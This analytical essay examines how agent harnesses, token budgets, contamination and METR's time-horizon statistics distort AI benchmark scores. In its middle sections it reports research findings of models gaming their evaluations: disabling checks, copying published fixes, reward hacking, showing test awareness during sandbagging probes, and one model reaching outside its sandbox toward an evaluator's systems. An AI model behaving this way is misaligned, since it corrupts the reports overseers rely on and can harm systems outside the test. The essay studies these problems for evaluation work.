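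The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models depend less on the harness, so evaluators shouldn't count on better models to remove the problem. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects SWE-bench Verified scores that range across harnesses from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Some narrowing is expected when scores have less room to rise, and the second range combines two models. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Models with higher average scores varied much less between harnesses on one measure of success (a correlation of −0.73), but there was hardly any relation on another (+0.16). Starace found that the strongest Claude model gained the most from structured scaffolds, and Claude Opus 5 varied by 27 points in the table above.

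### Comparing a score with maintainers' decisions

A project's maintainers might still reject a repair that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the independent evaluation group METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 AI-written repairs. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each one. The repairs covered 95 tasks and came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

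This allows the V&V 20 comparison, $E = S - D$, where $S$ is the share of tasks on which a model passed the automated tests and $D$ is the share on which the maintainers would have merged its repair. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any repair that failed the tests. This assumption seems fair, since maintainers disagreed with a failing test result on only 1 of the 27 tasks where METR checked. Averaged over the five models, $E$ was 34.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.2.

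But the maintainers' decisions aren't a perfect measurement either. METR also gave them 47 human repairs that the projects had really merged, and they accepted only 68%. To correct for this strictness, METR divided the AI systems' merge rate by 0.68. Its two published averages imply that about 57.6% of attempts passed the tests and about 22.7% would have been merged, which becomes 33.4% after the correction:

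$$E = 57.6 - 33.4 = 24.2 \text{ points}$$

METR gives this a standard error of 2.7 points, which does not include the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 repairs, that figure has a standard error of about 6.8 points, enough to shift the corrected merge rate by about 3.3. If the two uncertainties are independent, they combine to

$$u = \sqrt{2.7^2 + 3.3^2} \approx 4.3 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval for $E$ then runs from about 16 to 33 points. It doesn't account for the possibility that a different four maintainers would have been systematically harsher or more lenient. Even so, the benchmark almost certainly overstated how often these models produced code that maintainers would accept.

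The comparison doesn't show that the models can't write acceptable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a repair after the first review. Some repairs were rejected for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which better instructions might have prevented. Others were rejected because they didn't solve the problem or broke something else, despite passing the tests. Someone who cares only whether the code works would need a different $D$, and would probably find a smaller error.

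The result also applies only to those five models, the newest released in September 2025. Subtracting 24 points from a 2026 model's score would repeat the mistake of extending the nozzle's error line to 6 MPa. It also isn't clear whether the gap was growing or shrinking. Across all five models it grew by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at release, the growth was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

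Reviews like these take expert time, so evaluators often compare a benchmark with other benchmarks instead. Hardy and colleagues used their statistical model of HAL to rank AI models on four benchmarks that the statistical model had not used. Its rankings agreed with the actual rankings better than simple average scores did (0.79 against 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement), but each comparison involved only 6 to 20 AI models. Such agreement is weaker evidence than the maintainers' decisions, because two benchmarks can share a fault. If both accept any code that passes their tests, they may agree closely and both score models too high.

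### One harness for every model, or the best for each?

Evaluators disagree about whether to test every model in one standard harness or to give each model the harness that suits it best. Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading commercial products such as Claude Code to see what the best systems can do. It warns that a harness customised for each model may end up tuned to the test.

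That risk exists even if nobody cheats. Suppose five harnesses are equally good for a model, and each gives a score with an independent random error of 3 points. The highest of the five scores will be about 3.5 points above the model's true score on average, because the evaluator picked the luckiest result. A rival tested in only one harness gets a score that is not inflated on average. *Harness-Bench* deals with this by choosing a harness on some tasks and measuring the gain on others.

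The main argument against standardising on one harness is that no harness is neutral. In Li and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 5 ranked first in OpenHands, but GPT-6 Astra ranked first by 30 points in PI. Zhang and colleagues accept comparisons made in a single harness if the evaluator describes it fully, since the ranking holds only for that harness. They alternatively suggest testing every model in several harnesses and reporting how often the ranking changes.

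Running each model in its developer's own harness doesn't always show its best performance either. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that developers' own scores for Claude and Gemini models beat the best open-source results by 2 to 4 points, which it attributes to the scaffold. But Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra scored higher in another harness than in OpenAI's Codex on all three of their benchmarks. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude Opus 5 on two benchmarks but trailed OpenHands by 8 points on the third. An evaluator who wants a model's best performance has to try several harnesses, including those made by the developer's competitors.

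Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that standardisation limits what benchmarks can reveal about the strongest systems. They would supplement benchmarks with a few long, realistic tasks on which people may help an agent past irrelevant obstacles. In their first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000, with one avoidable intervention by a person. The trial is good evidence that an agent can do the job but little evidence of how often one would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such trials can't rank models cleanly.

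Much of the disagreement goes away once the evaluator says what the score is for. A company that has already chosen a model should test it in the harness it will deploy. *When Agents Fail* (2026) similarly recommends consulting a model's own results when the model is known. It also found that OpenCode suited all three of its main models about equally well, so OpenCode is a reasonable choice for a shared harness. One harness isn't enough for judging a dangerous ability, since an evaluator who had tested Claude Opus 5 only in PI would have reported about half of what it could do in OpenHands.

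Ranking models is the hard case, and a single standard harness seems weaker for this than several shared harnesses chosen before anyone sees the results. Using several would limit both the luck in picking a winner and the bias of any one design. Each extra harness adds cost because all the models must be run again. But Hardy and colleagues estimate that evaluators could cut HAL's tasks to about 14 per benchmark and still rank models with a reliability of about 0.71, for roughly $8,000 instead of more than $47,000. Some of that saving could pay for more harnesses. With several harnesses, the evaluator would report for the two models on Terminal-Bench 4 that GPT-6 Astra led in three out of four, and that Claude Opus 5's lead in the other was within the noise.

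## Which assumptions have newer AI systems broken?

When new models break a harness's assumptions, some of the resulting errors make the models look weaker than they are, and others make them look stronger. Adding a fixed safety margin to every score therefore wouldn't correct the errors.

### The budget is large enough

Evaluators could once use a small token budget with little loss of accuracy. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that older models lost track of their work, recovered badly from mistakes and planned poorly, so a larger budget raised costs but did little to improve results.

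That began to change with models released in November 2025. AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models released before and during that month on hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. The newer models productively used 10 to 50 times the typical budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

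AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 points. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million would report that the model can barely do such tasks. But evaluators can't simply keep raising the limit, because the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. At 50 million, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive one.

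Small token budgets distort the results of long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the time a skilled person would need for each task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to complete it, across 78 of the institute's hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The tokens grew as the human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. An expert would need about 20 hours to break completely into The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated computer networks, and no model did so with a budget below 30 million tokens.

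The gain of up to 59% that OpenAI cites in its playbook came from these simulated networks. AISI found that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. A later version levelled off before the limit, after completing an average of most of the network's 32 steps. The much weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, apparently because it could get no further. A flat curve is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator also considers how much of the test remains unsolved.

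Hacking may be unusually suited to large budgets, since an agent can see whether an attack has worked and try again. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether the effect extends to other fields. They ran six models on five benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task, and measured the gain from going beyond the usual budget:

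| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
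| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The margins on the first two rows are almost as wide as the gains, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The assumption still seems to hold for HealthBench, where every model levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help little when a model can't check its own work. Gains on the two programming benchmarks are small mainly because their usual budgets can already be large. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens on those benchmarks improved performance by about 25%, so an evaluator who cut the budget to save money would underestimate the models.

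Newer models usually gained more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than most of their successors. A fixed budget can therefore understate each new generation's ability by more, making progress look slower than it is. The newest of the six models came out in March 2026, so budgets that were large enough for these six may already be too small for models released since.

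However, ordinary users would not get some of the measured gain. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers and counted a run as a success if any of them was right. In half of the runs, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with that feedback and only 9.3 without it. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Counting any correct answer as a success, as pass@k also does, makes sense for an attacker who can see when a break-in succeeds, but not for a doctor who has to rely on the final answer.

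Small budgets can also make comparisons with people unfair. joelbkr's blog post *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* gives the example of WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems that would each take a person a few hours. That labour would cost hundreds of dollars, while the agents spend at most a few dollars per run.

### The harness keeps what the model needs

A large budget helps little if the harness throws away the model's work. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and models score higher if they need fewer moves relative to people. ARC Prize chose a plain harness without tools so that weaknesses would be easy to see and every model would face the same conditions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that both models scored below 0.5%.

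The next OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also did badly, and the company reviewed the model's attempts to find out why. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the poor results to two features of the harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, and it dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

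Deleting private reasoning would presumably have mattered less for an older model that did most of its thinking in the visible conversation. OpenAI trains its current models to build on their earlier private reasoning and to continue from a summary when a conversation gets too long. When OpenAI restored both features, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

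OpenAI had an obvious interest in a better score. The news site The Decoder pointed out that the company had not used the official test environment when its 38.3% overtook Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. But ARC Prize later found an even larger effect in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, while the alternative kept its reasoning and used compaction:

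| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

With its memory intact, this model plays about as well at any effort setting. Someone who saw only the standard results would conclude that it needs a lot of reasoning to play well. The alternative harness also cost less, at about $17,000 for the maximum setting compared with $26,000 for the standard one.

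ARC Prize now reports both results, though it believes that a future AI with human-level generality should be able to handle the standard harness. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet told critics that letting providers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but he accepts this if the settings and costs are clear.

### A pass means the model solved the task

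When tests consisted of questions and answers, a model had no way to tamper with the scorer. An agent can run code and often has internet access, which gives it many more ways to pass. *Background*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), adds that developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for scoring well on training tasks. If those tasks have loopholes, the model may learn to look for loopholes elsewhere.

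CAISI, part of NIST, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers built it. The definition doesn't require a model to break a stated rule, because the score is equally misleading either way. The centre used an AI tool to search the records of its own past tests, and its staff checked every successful case the tool found.

CAISI discovered that GPT-5 had found a published walkthrough of a hacking puzzle and submitted the answer from it. OpenAI's o3 was supposed to repair a software library, but it downloaded a newer version and read how the developers had fixed it. o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that was setting off a check in the code, but it disabled the check instead. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw that would freeze a server. It overloaded the server with random data instead, and the scorer accepted the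 result.

Other users of SWE-bench Verified found agents reading the later version history, so Epoch AI deletes that history. CAISI saw Claude Opus 4 do the same, but the model never viewed the fix for its own task.

Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks. It occurred in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and in about the same share on SWE-bench Verified. Both rates are well within the noise of the benchmark scores. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, the rate was at least 4.8%. At that rate, if a hypothetical model passed 20% of runs, nearly a quarter of its successes would be false. These rates come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the search may have missed some cases.

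Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured cheating more directly by building versions of common benchmarks that models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by contrast, found no clear relationship between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat on hacking tests, though all the models in the analysis sometimes did. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI thinks that how a developer trains a model affects the rate more than ability alone does. The two studies probably differ because AISI counted attempts, including failed ones, on tasks that normally have an honest solution, whereas a model can pass an impossible task only by finding a loophole that works.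 Stronger models are probably better at that. Even if they don't try to cheat more often, they could inflate their scores more by succeeding more often.

Cheating can change a headline result considerably. METR's estimate of the length of task GPT-5.4 could handle fell from about 13 hours to 6 when reviewers excluded successes that came from reward hacking. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated such cases. Evaluators who review their runs can remove much of this error. AISI says it manually checks the transcripts behind all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected.

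The error also makes comparisons unfair. A model that uses the intended method gets a lower score than an equally able model that takes a shortcut, so a buyer who goes by score may choose the less trustworthy one.

### The tasks are new to the model

An evaluator could once keep a test out of a model's training data by building it from material that appeared after the data's cutoff date. This protection stops working when a developer releases a model with newer training data, which now happens several times a year.

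Epoch AI's InnovationEval shows how quickly newer models can break the assumption that they have not seen the answer. It asks models to invent a machine-learning technique that works as well as one from a recent human paper they have never seen. Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method from January 2026 in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. By the time of the report in October, two newer models already knew about the method. They did better but did not fully solve the task either.

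The newer models' results are weak evidence of whether they can invent such a method, because remembering an idea is much easier than coming up with it. The results can still show that a model has trouble carrying out the research, if it knows the answer but can't make it work fully. The original test could not have separated that problem from a lack of ideas. But anyone who compared all four models on one chart would mistake some of the effect of newer training data for progress in invention.

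Agents with internet access can also look up answers during the test, even if the benchmark is newer than the model. Scale AI, another evaluator, found models doing this and blocked their access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks. Performance fell by about 15%, according to CAISI. Kapoor and colleagues point out in their paper on open-world evaluations that the information available online also grows over time. An agent that repeats a test a year later may have an easier task, even if its training and the harness haven't changed.

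Training on tasks that resemble the test can also raise a model's score. Kapoor and colleagues note that any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on. Harbor, for instance, is also a training platform. Keeping the exact test questions secret therefore does not prevent the teaching to the test that Salaudeen and colleagues warn about.

Testing agents on unpublished work prevents them from using leaked answers or looking answers up. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* took the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, as written down by the papers' authors, and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. These authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Since the agents had no answer to copy, this is good evidence that they could not do those two projects. However, the authors knew that AI had written the papers and may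 have preferred their own approach. Budget was not the obstacle, because both agents finished with more than half of their API budget unspent.

### The model doesn't react to being tested

A staged situation with instructions, files and an incentive to misbehave gives a model many more clues that it is being tested than a single short question does. If the model notices, it might behave better than usual, or it might deliberately do badly, which evaluators call sandbagging.

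Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It gave the model information suggesting that high scores might lead its developers to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on both versions of one test and 99.6% on another. But Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples.

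The correct answers could mean that GPT-5.5 has no tendency to sandbag, or that it recognised a test of honesty and behaved accordingly. Since almost every answer was correct, the model must have answered correctly in nearly all of the 48% of samples with weaker signs of suspicion or none, which favours the first explanation. But a model's silence about a test is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test, since AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning the cheating in their reasoning.

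The 0% in the comparison samples suggests that the incentive to underperform made the situation look staged. If so, suspicion will be most common in the tests where evaluators most need natural behaviour, and a more realistic background might not help much unless the incentive is also realistic.

A model that recognizes it is being tested could hide a dangerous ability, which makes it look weaker than it is, or behave well only because it is being observed, which makes it look safer than it is. Apollo's test found very little sign that GPT-5.5 hides abilities. The test was not designed to measure whether the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is checking, so its results shouldn't reassure anyone about that.

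### One agent is the right unit to test

Most harnesses run one agent at a time, which suited the products of a few years ago, when a person usually talked to one chatbot. Developers now also combine agents into teams. In one project surveyed by Kapoor and colleagues, hundreds of agents worked together to write a web browser with a million lines of code.

A team of AI agents can behave worse than its members do alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) traced much of this difference on software and consulting tasks to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists also see in groups of people. Agents in a team checked less, and more often ignored a problem or passed it to someone else. Letting them talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

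A company that tested each agent separately could therefore approve a team that is less safe than any individual result suggested. Testing one team together would only partly solve this, because the result can change when the company reorganises the team, even if every model stays the same. The harness would have to include the agents' roles and communication rules, as well as their tools and prompts.

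Single-agent tests probably underestimate the ability of a team of agents on work that divides easily, because one agent may run out of time or context on a project that a team could finish in parallel. Srinivasan and colleagues' results concern safety, so they don't show how large this effect is.

### The tested version is the one people use

A product such as ChatGPT now adds filters, instructions and memory management to its model. A tester who reaches the model through a developer interface may get only some of these, even though the results appear under the same name.

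This led to a dispute over election information in autumn 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

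If the non-profit is right, missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate. Anthropic's objection was still reasonable, since most voters use the website or app. The best way to settle it would be to publish results for the same questions, asked on the same days through both routes. Microsoft said it has since improved Copilot's election answers, so the October figure for Copilot may already be out of date.

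Two versions of a model can also share a name. AISI tested an earlier and a later version of Claude Mythos Preview on its pair of simulated networks. The earlier version completed only one network. The later version was the first model to complete both, as McFadyen and colleagues note. Anyone who applied the earlier result to both versions would have underestimated the later one.

Evaluators sometimes deliberately test a different version from the one users get. OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. Testing without safeguards makes sense for measuring a dangerous ability, because a model that refuses a task would otherwise score the same as one that can't do it. But the result would be a poor guide to what ordinary users can get the product to do, so evaluators have to report which version produced each score.

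### The test environment is sealed

Harness designers put agents in containers and often block the network, assuming that this will keep the agents' actions from affecting anything outside the test. That assumption was probably more reliable when models had little skill at hacking and gave up sooner.

A setup mistake made one of AISI's hacking tests impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage and leaked nothing, but could have worked against less secure systems. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

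If evaluators wrongly assume that a model will stay in its environment, the model could get out and find answers or change its score, which would make it look more able than it is. Unlike mistakes about the other assumptions, this one can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test.

| Assumption | Main evidence | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| The budget is large enough | Up to 59% better performance on simulated networks with 100 million tokens than with 10 million | Looks weaker |
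| The harness keeps what the model needs | GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort scored 62.7% in one harness and 98.6% in another | Looks weaker |
| A pass means the model solved the task | Cheating produced at least 4.8% of results on one hacking benchmark | Looks stronger |
| The tasks are new to the model | Two newer models already knew the method they were supposed to invent | Looks stronger |
| The model doesn't react to being tested | Signs of suspicion in 52% of samples against 0%, though the answers stayed correct | Weaker if it hides an ability, safer if it behaves better |
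| One agent is the right unit to test | Agents in teams checked less and ignored more problems | Looks safer, and perhaps less able |
| The tested version is the one people use | Disputed election answers, and two versions of Mythos Preview with different results | Either |
| The test environment is sealed | A model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems from outside | Looks stronger, with a risk of real harm |

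## What happens to a measurement when systems reach the end of its range?

A harness can avoid all of those mistakes and still stop being useful because its tasks have become too easy for the models. A model's failures show roughly where its ability ends. Once the best models pass most of the hardest tasks, which evaluators call saturation, an evaluator can tell that they are at least as good as the test requires, but not how much better they are.

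Saturation is obvious on a test scored out of 100, because the scores bunch up near the top. It is easier to miss when evaluators convert the scores to a scale with no maximum. METR does this with its time horizon, the task length at which it predicts a model will succeed half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not the AI system, which is usually much faster.

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, and its chart of horizons by release date became one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. The *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR publishes its data and writes about its own mistakes, so outsiders can follow what happened as models approached the longest tasks.

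### How METR turns passes and failures into hours

Version 1.1 of METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person a few seconds. Another 157 take between about a minute and 30 hours, and the remaining five are long research-engineering problems.

METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals to attempt it with the same instructions as the AI system. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{1 \times 4}$, or two hours, while the ordinary average would be 2.5. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate.

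Each model attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. METR then fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, and METR fits $h$ and $\beta$ separately to each model's results. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two changes the bracket by as much as going from four to eight.

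The same curve gives the 80% horizon. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so $\beta \log(h/t) = \log 4$. Solving for $t$ gives

$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The Decoder reported that METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These figures imply a slope of about 0.585, since $289 \times (1/4)^{1/0.585}$ is about 27. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's estimates for GPT-5 as 137 minutes and 25 minutes, which imply a steeper slope of about 0.815. Opus 4.5's horizon was more than twice as long as GPT-5's at 50%, but only two minutes longer at 80%.

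These slopes lead to the odd prediction that Opus 4.5 will fail about 3.5% of one-minute tasks and GPT-5 only 1.8%. Opus 4.5 might be less reliable on easy tasks, but the difference could also arise because each model's curve has only two parameters. Thomas Kwa explains in a post for METR that getting better at hard tasks can lower a model's estimated 80% horizon, because the fit can't adjust the top and bottom of the curve separately.

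A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, while they would expect about 60% if attempts were independent. The number of different tasks therefore matters more than the number of attempts at each.

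### Why assumptions matter more near the edge

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the current figure as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours.

METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly drawing tasks at random from its suite, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and refitting the curve to each draw. Some draws contain very few long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, so the fitted curve falls slowly and doesn't reach 50% until far beyond the longest task. The upper limit of 66 hours therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. Roy and Oberkampf's nozzle had the same problem at 6 MPa, where a line and a parabola gave very different errors.

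Near the edge of a suite's range, the estimated horizon depends on the slope. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks and the suite has hardly any longer ones. Its 50% horizon would be about 10 hours with a slope of 0.6, but only 4.7 hours with a slope of 0.9. Testing the model on plenty of five-hour and ten-hour tasks would show which slope was right, but without them the estimate depends on whatever else sets the slope.

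In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry examined several such influences. One was a mistake in METR's fitting software, which penalized large values of $\beta$ and so made every curve slightly too shallow. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a shallow curve reaches 50% too late and the horizon looks too long. For weak models, most of the tasks are longer than the horizon, which makes it look too short. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

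Very easy tasks can cause a similar error. Barry altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

The fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. When a model fails a task, a prediction of 99.9% success is penalised three times as much as a prediction of 90%. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed trivial tasks, which made the whole fitted curve shallower and pushed the 50% point further out. Without those failures, the slope rises from about 0.6 to more than 0.9. Barry found that this change substantially lowered the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the end of the suite.

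One way to reduce this problem is to use the same slope for every model. When Barry tested different curves on groups of tasks left out of the fit, the shared-slope version predicted the results best. It puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 8.4 hours.

The estimate also depends heavily on a few long tasks. The prompts and solutions for about 15% of the suite are public, including all five research-engineering problems. Using only the private tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%, but lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from excluding the research-engineering problems, one of which Opus 4.6 always solved and Opus 4.5 never did.

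The evidence for contamination is weak, although the drop looks like a sign of it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised these problems. Opus 4.6 is also good at similar optimisation work elsewhere. Barry thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. If so, the higher figure includes a real strength that the lower one leaves out, and neither is clearly a better measure of software work in general.

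### Errors in the task lengths

METR's curve treats each task length as exact, but people work at very different speeds. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four.

Random errors in estimates of task length don't cancel out at the end of a range. Suppose two tasks each take 8 hours, but an expert estimates 4 hours for one and 16 for the other. The second is then counted among the longest tasks in the suite, and a model that passes it gets credit for 16 hours of work. The tasks labeled as longest are therefore likely to include many overestimates. Errors also blur the relationship between task length and success, which tends to make the curve too shallow.

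To estimate the effect, Barry added extra random errors to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated backwards to a suite with no errors. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, but Barry couldn't rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%. As a simpler check, Barry counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, so a few wildly overestimated tasks can't fully explain the long horizons.

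| How to estimate Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon | Hours |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12.0 |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a pass | 9 |
| Use one slope for all models | 8.4 |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | 7.6 |
| Use private tasks only | 7.2 |
| Use private tasks only and adjust for errors in task lengths | 5.3 |

The second row is a test of the method, since the model didn't actually pass all those tasks. The other rows reflect choices a careful analyst could defend. All of them give less than 12 hours, which suggests that the standard estimate was too high. The lowest is at the bottom of METR's interval. Barry still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these decisions.

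### Deciding which passes count

METR added GPT-5.4 to its chart in April 2026. Excluding the model's reward hacking cut its estimate from about 13 hours to 6. Most of the statistical choices for Opus 4.6 changed that model's estimate by less.

METR looks for such cases by searching the records of each run with language models, with keywords and by hand. Several people then check the suspicious runs and decide whether to change any scores. Near the end of the test's range, only a few long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%, so changing the scores on some of them can move the horizon by hours.

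METR's interval can't account for exploited loopholes, because it covers only the random choice of tasks and attempts. If a model exploits loopholes in a tenth of its long tasks, doubling the number of similar tasks would narrow the interval around the same wrong answer.

The lower figure is better for judging what a model can do without cheating, but it could be slightly too low, because GPT-5.4 might have solved some of those tasks properly if it hadn't found a shortcut. To find out, METR would have to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks.

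### How the suite changed

The original suite had 170 tasks, 14 of which took a person eight hours or more. That was enough in March 2025, when the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. By the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

In January 2026, METR released version 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, partly because some had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that were easy to exploit. It also re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. These are some of the results in minutes:

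| Model | First suite | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

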